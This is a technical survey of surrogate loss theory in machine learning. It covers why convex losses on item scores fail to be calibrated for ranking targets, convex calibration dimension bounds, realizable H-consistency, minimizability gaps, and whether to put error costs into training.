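Suppose 60% of judges rank three items A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. The order A, B, C reverses two preferences of each judge in the second group, so its expected pairwise disagreement is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The order B, A, C reverses one preference of every judge, so its expected disagreement is 1.0. The other four orders are worse, so A, B, C is best. It also agrees with every majority: 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C.

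The standard convex approach applies the logistic loss to score differences. If p(a, b) is the share of judges who prefer a to b, the expected loss is

Σ p(a, b) log(1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b)))), summed over all ordered pairs.

Setting the derivative with respect to u(a) to zero gives

Σ 1/(1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b)))) = Σ p(a, b), where both sums run over the other items b.

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for item a against the other items, and the right side is the actual number. Items with higher scores have more predicted wins, so the scores rank the items by total wins. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves this in general and notes that the ordering is the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule.

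Here B has 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 wins, A has 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and C has 0.4. The fitted scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C, so the output is B, A, C. These scores imply that 58% of judges prefer B to A, but 60% actually prefer A to B. B ranks first because every judge prefers it to C, which is not evidence about whether B is better than A.

This result would suit a designer who wanted a Borda count, and B has some appeal because no judge ranks it last. But the logistic loss is inconsistent for pairwise disagreement, so more data of the same kind will not change the result.

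### Hard targets and easy cases

*On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2010) gave a general reason to expect convex surrogates to be inconsistent when the goal is to minimize pairwise disagreement. In a graph of the items, an arrow runs from i to j whenever judges on balance prefer i to j, weighted by the size of the net preference. The best order is the one whose backward arrows, from lower-ranked to higher-ranked items, have the smallest total weight. When the arrows form cycles, finding that order means solving the feedback arc set problem, which is NP-hard. If a surrogate were consistent and we could minimize it in polynomial time, sorting its scores would solve that problem. Most convex losses can be minimized in polynomial time, so they cannot be consistent for this goal unless P = NP.

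No convex loss on score differences is consistent, even when the best order is easy to find. Duchi and colleagues prove this for a low-noise case in which, whenever judges on balance prefer i to j and j to k, the net preference for i over k is at least the sum of the net preferences for i over j and j over k. This condition rules out cycles, so the arrows directly give the best order. The result holds whatever function of preference strength weights the loss terms. A variant that demands larger score gaps for stronger preferences also fails.

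The proof uses three items, here called X, Y and Z, and judges who each make one comparison. Half say X is better than Z, 24% say Z is better than X, 25% say X is better than Y, and 1% say Y is better than Z. The net preferences are 0.26 for X over Z, 0.25 for X over Y and 0.01 for Y over Z, which just meets the low-noise condition. The best order is X, Y, Z. But the logistic loss is lowest when the scores are about 0.79 for X, 0 for Z and −2.47 for Y, which puts Y last even though no judge placed Z above Y. Nearly all of Y's comparisons were losses to the strongest item, and these lower its score much more than its rare wins raise it.

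In this example, the expected disagreement is only slightly worse, at 0.25 instead of 0.24. The difference also depends on some pairs being compared far more often than others. When all pairs are compared equally often, minimizing the logistic loss orders items by total wins, which is the best order under low noise.

Duchi and colleagues found a convex loss that works under low noise. It is linear in the score differences, with a penalty that keeps the scores from growing without limit, and its minimizer orders items by wins minus losses. For X, Y and Z, these differences are 0.51, −0.24 and −0.27, which gives the right order. In an experiment with 100,000 film ratings, the average test disagreement with the largest training set was 0.461 for the linear loss and 0.474 for both the hinge and logistic losses. The improvement is small, but the linear loss did best in all but one run. For the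 judges of A, B and C, who don't meet the low-noise condition, the linear loss still outputs B, A, C.

### Why no convex loss on the scores can succeed

Duchi and colleagues had ruled out particular families of losses, and their general argument depended on P ≠ NP. Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari removed both restrictions in *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking* (2012). They prove that, even with three items, no convex loss with one score per item is calibrated for pairwise disagreement, AP or ERR when the ranking comes from sorting the scores.

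The jaguar example illustrates the proof for ERR. Pages 1 and 2 are about the animal, and page 3 is about the car. Two orders are tied for best: 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1.

1. A calibrated surrogate must allow both orders. A slight change in the users' preferences would make either order the only best one, and near-minimal scores would then have to produce it. The expected surrogate loss changes only slightly with the preferences, so scores close to the minimum for the original users must produce each order as well.
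2. If the loss is convex, so is the set of scores whose expected loss lies within a given distance of the minimum. It therefore contains the whole straight line between a score vector that produces 1, 3, 2 and one that produces 2, 3, 1.
3. Page 1 starts above page 2 on this line and ends below it, so at some point their scores are equal. Page 3 is then above both, below both or tied with them.
4. Sorting breaks ties at random. In each of the three cases, some of the resulting orders have the two animal pages next to each other, and those orders have a lower ERR.

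So scores arbitrarily close to the surrogate's minimum can give a worse ranking, which contradicts calibration. For AP, the same argument applies to pages 1 and 3, because the best orders put the car page first or last, never in the middle.

For pairwise disagreement, Calauzènes and colleagues mix judges who rank three items 1, 2, 3 with judges who only say that 3 is better than 1. If 75% of the judges are in the second group, the best orders are 2, 3, 1 and 3, 1, 2, each with an expected disagreement of 0.5. These two orders rank items 2 and 3 in opposite ways. Near a tie between the scores of items 2 and 3, any order other than these two has an expected disagreement of at least 0.75.

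Calauzènes and Usunier later proved that a convex surrogate for score-and-sort exists if and only if, for every label distribution, we can turn any best order into any other by repeatedly swapping adjacent items, with every order along the way also being best. They also proved that whenever some convex loss works, squared-error regression on suitable item values works too. A more elaborate convex loss may therefore need less data, but it can't work for any additional ranking targets.

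Non-convex losses can be calibrated for the remaining targets, but training is then no longer guaranteed to find the minimum. Calauzènes and Usunier prove that if such a loss is bounded and changes at a limited rate, it has bad local minima for some label distributions. The targets themselves have a similar problem. For ERR with eight items, nearly 70% of randomly drawn distributions had several orders that could not be improved by swapping two neighbouring items.

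Another option is to keep the convex loss but stop scoring each item and sorting by score. Ramaswamy and Agarwal prove that, for pairwise disagreement and MAP, the number of outputs must then grow with the square of the number of items. Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi (2018) explain in *Sharp Analysis of Learning with Discrete Losses* that turning those outputs into a ranking can itself be a hard problem.

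### Combining judgments before training

The impossibility proofs assume that the training loss is an average over individual judgments. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013), in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, drop this assumption. They first average many judgments for the same query, then cancel opposing preferences, and only then apply a convex loss:

Σ max(0, s(i, j) − s(j, i)) φ(u(i) − u(j)), summed over ordered pairs,

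where s(i, j) is the average strength of the preference for i over j. If φ is convex and non-increasing with a negative slope at zero, this is consistent for pairwise disagreement whenever the average preferences have no cycles.

For the judges of A, B and C, the weights are 0.2 for A over B, 0.2 for A over C and 1.0 for B over C. Because opposing preferences cancel, the 40% who prefer B to A no longer contribute a term of their own. No term now rewards placing B above A, so the loss leads to the ranking A, B, C. The cancelling also means that the loss is no longer a simple average over judges. If the preferences form cycles, the problem remains NP-hard.

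This approach requires repeated judgments of the same query. If each training label combines only two or three judgments, the logistic version still puts B narrowly ahead of A, because the majority in such a small group is often wrong. With four judgments per label, it outputs the order A, B, C. When the overall majority is narrower, each label must combine more judgments. This is harder in web search, where many queries occur only once and there is nothing to average.

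Averaging can also change the target, though not for pairwise disagreement, where the disagreement with the average preferences equals the average disagreement. For ERR, Duchi and colleagues propose estimating from clicks how often each page satisfies a user, then sorting pages by those probabilities. This is optimal if the pages' relevances are independent. In the jaguar example they are not, because a user who wants one animal page also wants the other. Both animal pages have higher satisfaction rates, so the method puts them first and loses the variety that raises ERR.

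*Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (Cheng and Duchi, 2026; first released in 2025) gives a sharper contrast between single and combined judgments. Its target order ranks items by normalized wins. Item i's total is the sum, over each opponent j, of the share of j's losses that were to i. In the example, A gets 0.6/0.6 + 0.6/1.6 = 1.375, B gets 1.125 and C gets 0.5, so the target order is again A, B, C, though in other cases it can differ from the order based on pairwise disagreement.

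Cheng and Duchi prove that, with three or more items, no convex loss with one score per item is consistent for this target if each training example contains a single comparison. The shares depend on how often an item loses, which cannot be estimated from one comparison. If each example instead contains at least as many comparisons as there are items, ordinary regression is consistent. The label for item i is the sum of its observed shares, and training minimizes the squared difference between scores and labels. However many times item j loses in a batch, the expected share of those losses that went to i equals the true share, so the best scores equal the normalized wins.

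The observed shares only exist if every item has lost at least once, so the method ignores all other batches. This can waste much of the data at the minimum batch size, which has one comparison per item. If every item is equally likely to lose, 22% of batches are usable with three items and three comparisons, but only about one in 2,800 with ten items and ten comparisons. Raising the batch size to 30 comparisons makes 63% of the ten-item batches usable, but annotators then have to make 30 comparisons for a single input, and even more would be needed if some item rarely loses. Cheng and Duchi also consider combining labels from similar inputs, which would avoid repeated judgments but requires preferences to be similar across those inputs.

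## 2012–2016: How many numbers a model must output

Sorting one score per item fails for some ranking targets. Estimating the probability of every outcome works for all of them but may take millions of outputs. In 2012 Ramaswamy and Agarwal introduced the convex calibration dimension of a loss matrix, which is the smallest d for which some convex surrogate with d real-valued outputs, combined with some link, is calibrated for that matrix.

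Each output is a separate function of the input that the model has to learn, so a lower-dimensional surrogate is usually easier to train. But even a few outputs can take a lot of computation to turn into a decision, as happens with rankings.

If the surrogate didn't have to be convex, the dimension would always be 1. Designers could number the decisions from 1 to k, let the model output a single number u, and use the loss ℓ(y, t) of the decision t nearest to u. This surrogate is the target loss in another form, so it is calibrated. But it is flat almost everywhere, so gradient methods can't minimize it.

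### Two upper bounds

For a target with n outcomes, n − 1 outputs are always enough. The squared-error method for estimating probabilities uses one output per outcome, but the probabilities sum to 1, so the model can omit the last one and the link can compute it from the others. The surrogate regret is then the sum of the squared errors in the n − 1 estimates. When this regret is small enough, all n estimates are close to the true probabilities and the link picks a Bayes-optimal decision.

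The second upper bound depends on the loss matrix and can be much lower. Each decision has a column of n losses, one per outcome, which we can treat as a point in n-dimensional space. The affine dimension of the matrix is the dimension of the smallest line, plane or higher-dimensional flat that contains all these points. For example, the Hamming loss, which counts wrong bits, has the following columns for two-bit strings.

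| Outcome | Decide 00 | Decide 01 | Decide 10 | Decide 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first and last columns add up to (2, 2, 2, 2), and so do the middle two. The four points are the corners of a square, which lies in a plane, so the affine dimension is 2, whereas n − 1 is 3.

Ramaswamy and Agarwal prove that the convex calibration dimension is at most the affine dimension. In their construction, the model outputs a point z in the convex hull of the columns, the set of all their weighted averages. If the affine dimension is d, specifying z takes d numbers. When the outcome is y, the loss is the coordinate z(y). The expected loss Σ p(y) z(y) is linear in z, and therefore convex. It is lowest at the columns of the Bayes-optimal decisions.

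The link expresses z as a weighted average of the k columns and picks the decision with the largest weight, which is at least 1/k. The expected surrogate loss at z is the same weighted average of the expected target losses. If the chosen decision has target regret R, the surrogate regret is therefore at least R/k, so an output that leads to a wrong decision can't have expected surrogate loss arbitrarily close to the minimum.

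This proof is hard to turn into a training method, because the convex hull can be an awkward shape and the link requires finding the weights. In 2013, Ramaswamy, Agarwal and Tewari described a more practical surrogate in *Convex Calibrated Surrogates for Low-Rank Loss Matrices with Applications to Subset Ranking Losses*. Suppose the target loss has the form

ℓ(y, t) = c + Σ a(y, i) b(t, i), summed over i = 1, …, d.

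The model has d unconstrained outputs and minimizes the squared error Σ (u(i) − a(y, i))². The best u(i) is the expected value of a(y, i), so the expected target loss of decision t is c + Σ u(i) b(t, i). The link picks the decision with the lowest expected loss. The number of outputs can again be as low as the affine dimension. Subtracting the first column from every column doesn't change which decision is best, and it leaves a matrix that factors in this way with d equal to the affine dimension.

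### Why ties require more outputs

A lower bound on the number of outputs has to rule out every convex surrogate with fewer outputs. Ramaswamy and Agarwal proved such a bound, and *Unifying Lower Bounds on Prediction Dimension of Consistent Convex Surrogates* (Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner, 2021) gave a shorter proof for surrogates that attain their minimum.

Suppose the output u minimizes the expected surrogate loss at a label distribution p. If the surrogate is differentiable, its expected slope at u is zero in each of the d output directions:

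Σ p(y) ∂s(y, u)/∂u(i) = 0, for i = 1, …, d.

For a fixed u, these are d linear equations in the probabilities. Under any label distribution that satisfies them, the expected loss has zero slope at u, so by convexity u minimizes it. (At a kink, the same argument works with a suitable choice of slope for each outcome.) Distributions over n outcomes have n − 1 degrees of freedom, and d equations remove at most d of them. The set N(u) of distributions for which u is optimal therefore contains a flat slice through p that has dimension at least n − 1 − d and extends to the boundary of the set of label distributions.

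With three classes and one output, N(u) contains a line through p from one side of the triangle of label distributions to another. Calibration requires N(u) to fit inside a single Q(t), the set of distributions for which decision t is best. Under the 0-1 loss, the three sets meet at the center of the triangle, and no line through the center stays inside one of them. For example, the line along the border between Q(1) and Q(2) enters the interior of Q(3) past the center. One output is therefore not enough for three classes.

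The general bound counts directions. The feasible subspace dimension μ of Q(t) at p is the number of independent directions in which one can move a little from p, both forwards and backwards, without leaving Q(t). If m outcomes have positive probability at p, then

convex calibration dimension ≥ m − 1 − μ.

Suppose decisions t and t′ are both optimal at p. If a small change in the probabilities makes t better than t′, the opposite change makes it worse. So t remains optimal under small changes both ways along a direction only if all the tied decisions stay tied along it. The bound m − 1 − μ therefore counts the independent ways to break the tie. Where many decisions tie, small changes in many different directions each change which decision is optimal, and the surrogate's outputs have to distinguish them all.

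For the 0-1 loss with n classes, all classes tie under the uniform distribution. If the probabilities change by small amounts v(1), …, v(n) that sum to zero, class t remains among the best only if no other change is larger than v(t). It remains among the best after the opposite change only if no other change is smaller than v(t). Both conditions hold only if all the changes are equal, and therefore zero, since they sum to zero. So μ = 0 and the lower bound is n − 1, which matches the upper bound. The Lee–Lin–Wahba loss achieves this minimum because its n scores sum to zero, which leaves n − 1 free outputs.

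The two bounds also meet for any other target where all decisions tie at a distribution that gives every outcome positive probability. The number of independent ways to break such a tie equals the affine dimension. Ramaswamy and Agarwal state a lower bound that is one less, because they don't use the fact that the tie conditions are independent of the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. In *Exact Rank and Convex Calibration Dimension Lower Bounds for the Multi-Label F1 Loss*, Zhang (2026) counts that requirement when applying the same theorem to a measure of overlap between sets of labels.

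### What goes wrong with fewer outputs

Large classifiers sometimes output far fewer numbers than there are classes. In *Trading off Consistency and Dimensionality of Convex Surrogates for the Mode* (2024), Nueve, Kimpara and colleagues studied a common method for doing this. It assigns each class to a corner of a shape, uses the squared distance from the output to the correct class's corner as the loss, and predicts the class whose corner is nearest to the output.

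With four classes and two outputs, the corners could be (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 1). The best output is the average of the corners, weighted by the class probabilities. This average is (0, 0) if two classes at opposite corners each have probability 1/2, and also if the other two classes do. The link has to return the same class in both cases, so in one of them it predicts a class with probability zero. Nueve and colleagues call this a hallucination and prove that every surrogate of this type with fewer than n − 1 outputs produces one for some label distribution.

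The method still works when one class is likely enough. Suppose 2^d classes sit at the corners of a d-dimensional cube, and the most likely class has probability above 1/2. Each coordinate of the average then has the same sign as that class's corner, so the signs identify the class. With 1,024 classes, the model needs ten outputs instead of 1,023. Fitting more classes into the same number of dimensions requires stronger assumptions. For one shape with d! corners in d dimensions, the guarantee applies when the most likely class has probability above 1 − 1/d, which is 80% for 120 classes and five outputs. These conditions have to hold at every input, and designers may not know whether they do.

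Nueve and colleagues also propose training several smaller models that each compare some pairs of classes. For ten classes, nine models with five outputs each can compare all 45 pairs, which is enough to find the most likely class. This uses 45 outputs in total, more than the minimum of nine, but the models can train in parallel.

### One output for any number of ratings

For the distance loss |t − y|, a model needs only one output, u, however many ratings there are. This is because the expected value of the surrogate |u − y| is lowest at the median, which is also the best rating. Between two neighbouring ratings, the slope of this expected value is the probability that y is below u minus the probability that y is above u, so the expected value falls until u reaches the median and rises afterwards. The link rounds u to the nearest rating.

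Outputs near the median also give good predictions, because the target regret is never more than twice the surrogate regret, however many ratings there are. At a whole number t, the expected surrogate loss equals the expected target loss of predicting t, and between whole numbers it follows a straight line. If an output u rounds to t, then t has at least half the weight in this linear interpolation, so the surrogate regret is at least half the target regret. Outputs below the lowest rating or above the highest only add to the surrogate loss. For the customer with probabilities 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, the output 1.4 has an expected surrogate loss of 0.87, which is 0.12 above the minimum of 0.75. It rounds to one star, whose target regret is 0.20.

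A single output trained with squared error would not work, because the mean rating minimizes that loss. Probabilities of (0.6, 0, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8, 0) for one, two and three stars both give a mean of 1.8, but the best rating is one star for the first and two for the second.

The distance loss is easier than the 0-1 loss because its decisions are ordered. If every rating has positive probability, at most two ratings can tie for best, and they must be neighbours. The only way to break such a tie is to move probability from one side of the scale to the other, and one number is enough to represent that shift.

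### How far apart the bounds can be

On a scale from 1 to 100, the convex calibration dimension of the distance loss is 1, but its affine dimension is 99. The upper bound is so loose because the regression method behind it retains enough information to compare the expected losses of all 100 decisions, which is much more information than is needed to find the best one. For example, the customers with probabilities (0.40, 0.25, 0.35) and (0.25, 0.40, 0.35) both get the output u = 2. Two stars is the right decision for both, but its expected loss is 0.75 for the first and 0.60 for the second. The output doesn't include this difference, which doesn't affect the decision. Zhang makes the same point generally, that a convex surrogate may discard information about expected losses as long as it preserves which decision is best.

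The lower bound can also be too low. Finocchiaro and colleagues give the example of a three-class problem in which a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of 1/2. Abstaining is optimal when no class has a probability above 1/2. These distributions form a smaller triangle inside the triangle of all label distributions, with its corners at the midpoints of the sides. At the uniform distribution, abstaining is the only optimal decision, so the feasible subspace bound is 0. At (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), abstaining ties with predicting the third class, and the bound is 1.

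The argument about flat slices gives a stronger lower bound here than the feasible subspace dimension. If one output were enough, N(u) at the uniform distribution would contain a line that crosses the large triangle while staying inside the small one. That line could leave the large triangle only at two of the midpoints, but no line through the center passes through two midpoints. Two outputs are therefore necessary, and the n − 1 bound shows that they are sufficient. The feasible subspace dimension is weaker because it depends only on what happens close to p. For n classes, the lower bound it gives for abstention never exceeds a small constant, while the best surrogate that Ramaswamy and Agarwal cite uses a number of outputs that grows with log n.

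### Counts for common targets

| Target loss | Outputs needed | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 loss, n classes | n − 1 | 999 for 1,000 classes | All classes tie at the uniform distribution, and any change in the probabilities breaks the tie |
| Distance between ratings | 1 | 1 for 100 ratings | The median is the best decision |
| Hamming loss, r bits | At most r | 20 for 20 bits | The expected number of wrong bits depends only on each bit's own probability |
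| NDCG, r items | At most r | 10 for ten items | Each item contributes its expected normalized gain times a discount for its rank |
| Pairwise disagreement, r items | Between r(r − 1)/2 − 2 and r(r − 1)/2 | 43 to 45 for ten items | The best order depends on the net preference for each pair |
| Mean average precision, r items | Of order r²: between r(r − 1)/2 − 4 and r(r + 1)/2 | 41 to 55 for ten items | Pairs of items that are relevant to the same user affect the score |

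Ramaswamy and Agarwal derive these bounds, with losses defined so that lower is better. Counting the sum-to-one requirement separately can tighten some of them. Under Hamming loss and pairwise disagreement, all decisions tie when every outcome is equally likely, so the dimension equals the affine dimension, which is exactly r for Hamming loss and r(r − 1)/2 for pairwise disagreement (45 for ten items). For NDCG, r − 1 outputs are enough, since the model can fix one score at zero because sorting depends only on the differences between scores.

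These counts depend little on the number of possible outcomes. Strings of 20 bits have 1,048,576 possible values, so the 0-1 loss on whole strings needs 1,048,575 outputs, but the Hamming loss needs only 20. The two losses can also require different decisions. If the strings 110, 101 and 011 each have probability 1/3, every bit is more likely to be 1 than 0, so the best decision under the Hamming loss is 111. That prediction gets one bit wrong on average, while predicting any of the three possible strings gets 4/3 bits wrong on average. Minimizing the Hamming loss can therefore require predicting a string that never occurs, and a designer who finds that unacceptable needs a different target loss.

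In mean average precision, a page's contribution depends on which other relevant pages rank above it, so the model needs an output for each pair of pages as well as for each page. The output for a pair is the expected value, over users, of y(i)y(j) divided by the number of relevant pages, where y is 1 for a relevant page and 0 otherwise. For the jaguar query, this is 8/13 × 1/2 = 0.308 for the two animal pages and zero for an animal page and the car page. These values show that the two animal pages satisfy the same users, which scores for single pages do not show.

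### Where the hard problem goes

The entry for pairwise disagreement is compatible with the NP-hardness result of Duchi and colleagues, because their result assumes that sorting the scores after training produces the ranking. Under that assumption, they argued, a consistent convex surrogate that is easy to minimize would solve the feedback arc set problem. Sorting is fast, so the hard computation would have to happen in training. If the link can be any rule, the hard computation can happen in the link instead, and training can be easy.

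Ramaswamy and colleagues construct such a surrogate. In its smaller version, the model has one output for each pair of items and learns the net preference by squared-error regression. The label for a pair is 1 if a judge prefers i to j, −1 if the judge prefers j to i, and 0 if the judge has no preference. For the earlier judges of A, B and C, the best outputs are the net preferences, which are 0.2 for A over B, 0.2 for A over C and 1.0 for B over C. The link compares the six possible orders and picks A, B, C, the only one that reverses none of these preferences.

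With three items there are three pairs, so this surrogate has three outputs, as did the scoring methods that failed. Those methods failed because they sorted the scores, since three outputs are enough with a different link. Ten items have 45 pairs, however, and no link can make ten scores enough. The regression also works with a single judgment per query, provided the model can represent any function, because minimizing the squared error produces the average. The consistent loss that Duchi and colleagues proposed in 2013 had to average repeated judgments before training because it cancels opposing preferences first.

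The difficulty is now in the link, which must find the order that minimizes the total weight of the preferences it reverses. This is the feedback arc set problem, and the system has to solve it for every new query. A computer can try all 3.6 million orders of ten items, but thirty items have about 2.7 × 10³² orders. Faster methods exist, though no known method solves every case in polynomial time.

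Ramaswamy and colleagues also give a fast link that works when the true majority preferences have no cycles. It draws an arrow for each estimated net preference and deletes the weakest arrows one at a time until no cycles remain. It then returns an order that agrees with the remaining arrows. If two items are truly tied, a small estimation error can create an arrow between them and complete a false cycle. With accurate enough estimates, such arrows are weaker than all the genuine ones, so the procedure deletes them first.

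When the majority preferences have cycles, this shortcut can choose the wrong order. Suppose the net preferences are 0.15 for A over B, 0.10 for B over C, 0.10 for B over D, 0.12 for C over A and 0.12 for D over A. The shortcut deletes the two preferences with weight 0.10 and places C and D first, then A, then B. This order reverses preferences with a total weight of 0.20. The order B, C, D, A reverses only the preference for A over B, which has a weight of 0.15.

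Mean average precision has a similar problem. Regression on the outputs for pages and pairs of pages is easy, but finding the best order from them is a quadratic assignment problem. Such problems are usually NP-hard, and Ramaswamy and colleagues conjecture that this one is too. They prove that sorting by the single-page outputs alone is enough if the differences between those outputs are large compared with the effects of pairs.

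## From 2013: What changes when the model cannot represent every function

Consistency, calibration and the counts of outputs all assume that the model can represent any function. When it can't, a consistent loss may lead to worse decisions than an inconsistent one.

Long and Servedio (2013) showed in *Consistency versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification* that an inconsistent loss can outperform a consistent one when the model is linear. In their artificial problem, they drew inputs at random from a ball in 100 dimensions and gave each of ten classes a weight vector. The correct label was the class whose weight vector had the largest dot product with the input, so some linear model classifies every input correctly. They trained linear models on 10,000 examples and tested them on 10,000 more. Over five repetitions, test accuracy averaged 94.4% with the inconsistent Crammer–Singer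 loss and 87.5% with a consistent logistic loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no problem. In one repetition the gap was wider, at 94.2% versus 82.6%.

### An easy problem that a consistent loss gets wrong

Long and Servedio proved that this can happen even with unlimited data, using eight equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1. Each point is the only input in its class. Rare points, each making up 5% of the data, alternate with common points, each making up 20%. A linear model can score each class by the dot product of the input with that class's point. The correct class then scores 1 and the classes on either side score 0.71 (the cosine of 45°), so the model makes no mistakes.

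The failure is easiest to calculate for squared error, which is also consistent. The inputs have a mean square of 1/2 in every direction, so least squares multiplies each class's product by twice the class's frequency. At a rare point, the correct class scores 2 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.10. The common class next to it scores higher, at 2 × 0.20 × 0.71 = 0.28. The model therefore misclassifies all four rare points, which make up 20% of the data. Long and Servedio prove that minimizing the logistic loss also gives an error rate of at least 20% here.

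Both losses push each class's score towards a fixed value at every input, high for the class's own point and low for the other seven. No linear function can match these values at every input, and the one that comes closest favours the common classes. The Crammer–Singer loss depends only on the differences between scores. If we multiply the error-free scores by 3.5, the correct class leads by 3.5 × 0.29, or slightly more than 1, at every point, so the loss is zero.

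### Realizable H-consistency

Let H be the hypothesis set, the functions that a given architecture can represent. A loss is H-consistent if, for every data distribution, models in H whose surrogate loss approaches the lowest in H also approach the lowest target loss in H. Long and Servedio defined a weaker property, realizable H-consistency, which covers only distributions for which some model in H makes no errors. It requires that, for every such distribution, driving the surrogate loss to its minimum within H drives the error rate to zero.

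They prove that the Crammer–Singer loss has this property whenever H is closed under scaling, which means that multiplying a function in H by a constant gives another function in H. The proof has two steps:

1. Take a model in H that makes no errors and multiply its scores by a large constant. The correct class now leads by more than 1 at nearly all inputs, where the loss is zero. At the remaining inputs the loss is at most 1, and their share shrinks as the constant grows. The lowest loss in H is therefore zero.
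2. Every mistake has a loss of at least 1, so the error rate is never higher than the average loss. As the loss approaches zero, so does the error rate.

Linear models are closed under scaling, and so are deep networks with no squashing function on their outputs. The argument also works for softmax cross-entropy, the standard loss for neural classifiers, which equals log(1 + Σ exp(u(j) − u(y))), where the sum is over the wrong classes j. Scaling up error-free scores drives this loss to zero, and every mistake has a loss of at least log 2. The failure on the circle is therefore specific to losses that treat the classes separately.

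Realizable H-consistency and ordinary consistency do not imply each other. Realizable H-consistency does not guarantee good decisions on noisy data. For example, with class probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the Crammer–Singer loss produces a three-way tie even if the model can represent any function.

Designers can also keep the loss and change the scoring functions. *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency* (2020) derives a family of scoring functions for which the separate logistic and hinge losses recover an error-free linear model. To see why such a family might exist, suppose each class's score is its linear score minus the highest linear score among the other classes. The same class still scores highest, but only its score is positive, so a model that makes no errors also solves every yes-or-no problem. However, the training loss is no longer convex in the weights.

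Later work has applied these ideas to classifiers that can defer to an expert and used them to obtain negative results about losses for preference comparisons. Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026) recount the work on deferral in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*.

### H-consistency bounds and the minimizability gap

H-consistency, like consistency, concerns only the limit. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* therefore studies inequalities that hold for every model h in H. Let R_t(h) and R_s(h) be the model's average target and surrogate losses, and let R_t\*(H) and R_s\*(H) be the lowest averages that any model in H achieves. An H-consistency bound has the form

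R_t(h) − R_t\*(H) ≤ f(R_s(h) − R_s\*(H)),

where f is a non-decreasing function. If f is continuous at zero and f(0) = 0, the bound implies H-consistency.

Proofs of such bounds start from a single input, where H matters only through the outputs it allows. Moving from single inputs to averages introduces another quantity, the minimizability gap. For the surrogate it is

M_s(H) = R_s\*(H) − E[ inf S(h(x); p(x)) ],

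where E is the average over inputs x and the infimum is over the functions h in H. The first term is the loss of the best single function. The second is the average loss if one could choose a different function from H for each input. The gap is zero when one function is best at every input, or comes arbitrarily close to it. The target's gap, M_t(H), has the same definition with the target loss.

The hinge loss gives a simple bound. Suppose there are two classes, the inputs x have length at most 1, and H contains the linear functions w·x + b with w of length at most W and b between −B and B.

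1. At an input x, the possible outputs run from −r to r, where r = W‖x‖ + B. This range always includes −B to B.
2. Suppose +1 is the likelier class, with probability p, and let θ = 2p − 1. For outputs between −1 and 1, the expected hinge loss is 1 − θu. The best available output is the smaller of r and 1, so the lowest loss is 1 − θ·min(r, 1).
3. An output with the wrong sign has an expected loss of at least 1. Its surrogate regret is therefore at least θ·min(r, 1), which is at least θ·min(B, 1).
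4. The wrong decision has a target regret of θ. At every input, then, the target regret is at most the surrogate regret divided by min(B, 1).

Averaging over inputs gives

R_t(h) − R_t\*(H) ≤ [R_s(h) − R_s\*(H) + M_s(H)] / min(B, 1) − M_t(H).

For networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, the same bound holds with ΛB in place of B, where Λ limits the total size of the output weights.

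When M_s(H) is zero, perfect training finds the best decisions available in H. When it is positive, perfect training guarantees only that the target regret is at most M_s(H)/min(B, 1) − M_t(H). Suppose 90% of inputs are positive examples at x = 0.5 and 10% are negative examples at x = 0.3, and H contains the functions wx + b with w and b each between −1 and 1. The function x − 0.4 classifies everything correctly, but because its scores are only 0.1 and −0.1, its hinge loss is 0.9. The lowest hinge loss in H is 0.18, for the function x + 0.5, which predicts the positive class everywhere, with a 10% error rate. At each input separately, some function in H has zero loss, so M_s(H) is 0.18. The bound allows an error regret of up to 0.18, and the actual regret is 0.10.

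More data would not change either number, but a larger hypothesis set would. If the limits on w and b allow the function 10x − 4, the scores are 1 and −1, and the gap disappears. In practice, designers can't calculate the gap, because it depends on the unknown label probabilities.

A small gap matters more for smooth losses because the regret bound involves a square root. Under the squared loss with B of at least 1, a gap of 0.01 allows an error regret of up to 0.10. For the Crammer–Singer loss, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* proves that no useful bound exists in general, but that one does exist if some model in H makes no errors.

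Minimizing a convex loss is unlikely to always lead to the best model in H, because for linear rules, finding that model is the NP-hard problem that surrogates were meant to avoid.

### Whether to put the costs into training

Limited models also complicate the choice of how to account for some errors being worse than others. Suppose missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Designers can weight pneumonia cases 99 to 1 in the training loss, or they can train with ordinary cross-entropy and apply the 99-to-1 ratio afterwards, through the link. If the model can represent any function and has unlimited data, both methods predict pneumonia whenever its probability is above 1%. Researchers disagree about which works better with real models and data.

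In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on chest X-rays and on the CIFAR image collections. For the X-rays, they trained a 121-layer convolutional network on a data set of 91,324 images, each labelled with one disease or with none. For CIFAR, they fine-tuned a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. Most experiments gave one class 99 times the weight of any other. One X-ray experiment instead weighted every class by the inverse of its frequency.

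For the second method, they trained without weights and then adjusted each predicted probability q(y) to

w(y)q(y) / Σ w(j)q(j), summed over all classes j,

where w(y) is the weight of class y. This is the prediction that minimizes the expected weighted loss if the original probabilities are correct. With two classes, a 2% probability of pneumonia becomes 67%.

The table shows each run's best result on the test data, averaged over five runs. The loss is weighted cross-entropy, so lower is better. The decision score is the total weight of the correctly classified images, so higher is better, and its scale differs between tasks.

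| Class with 99 times the weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Decision score, weighted training | Decision score, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
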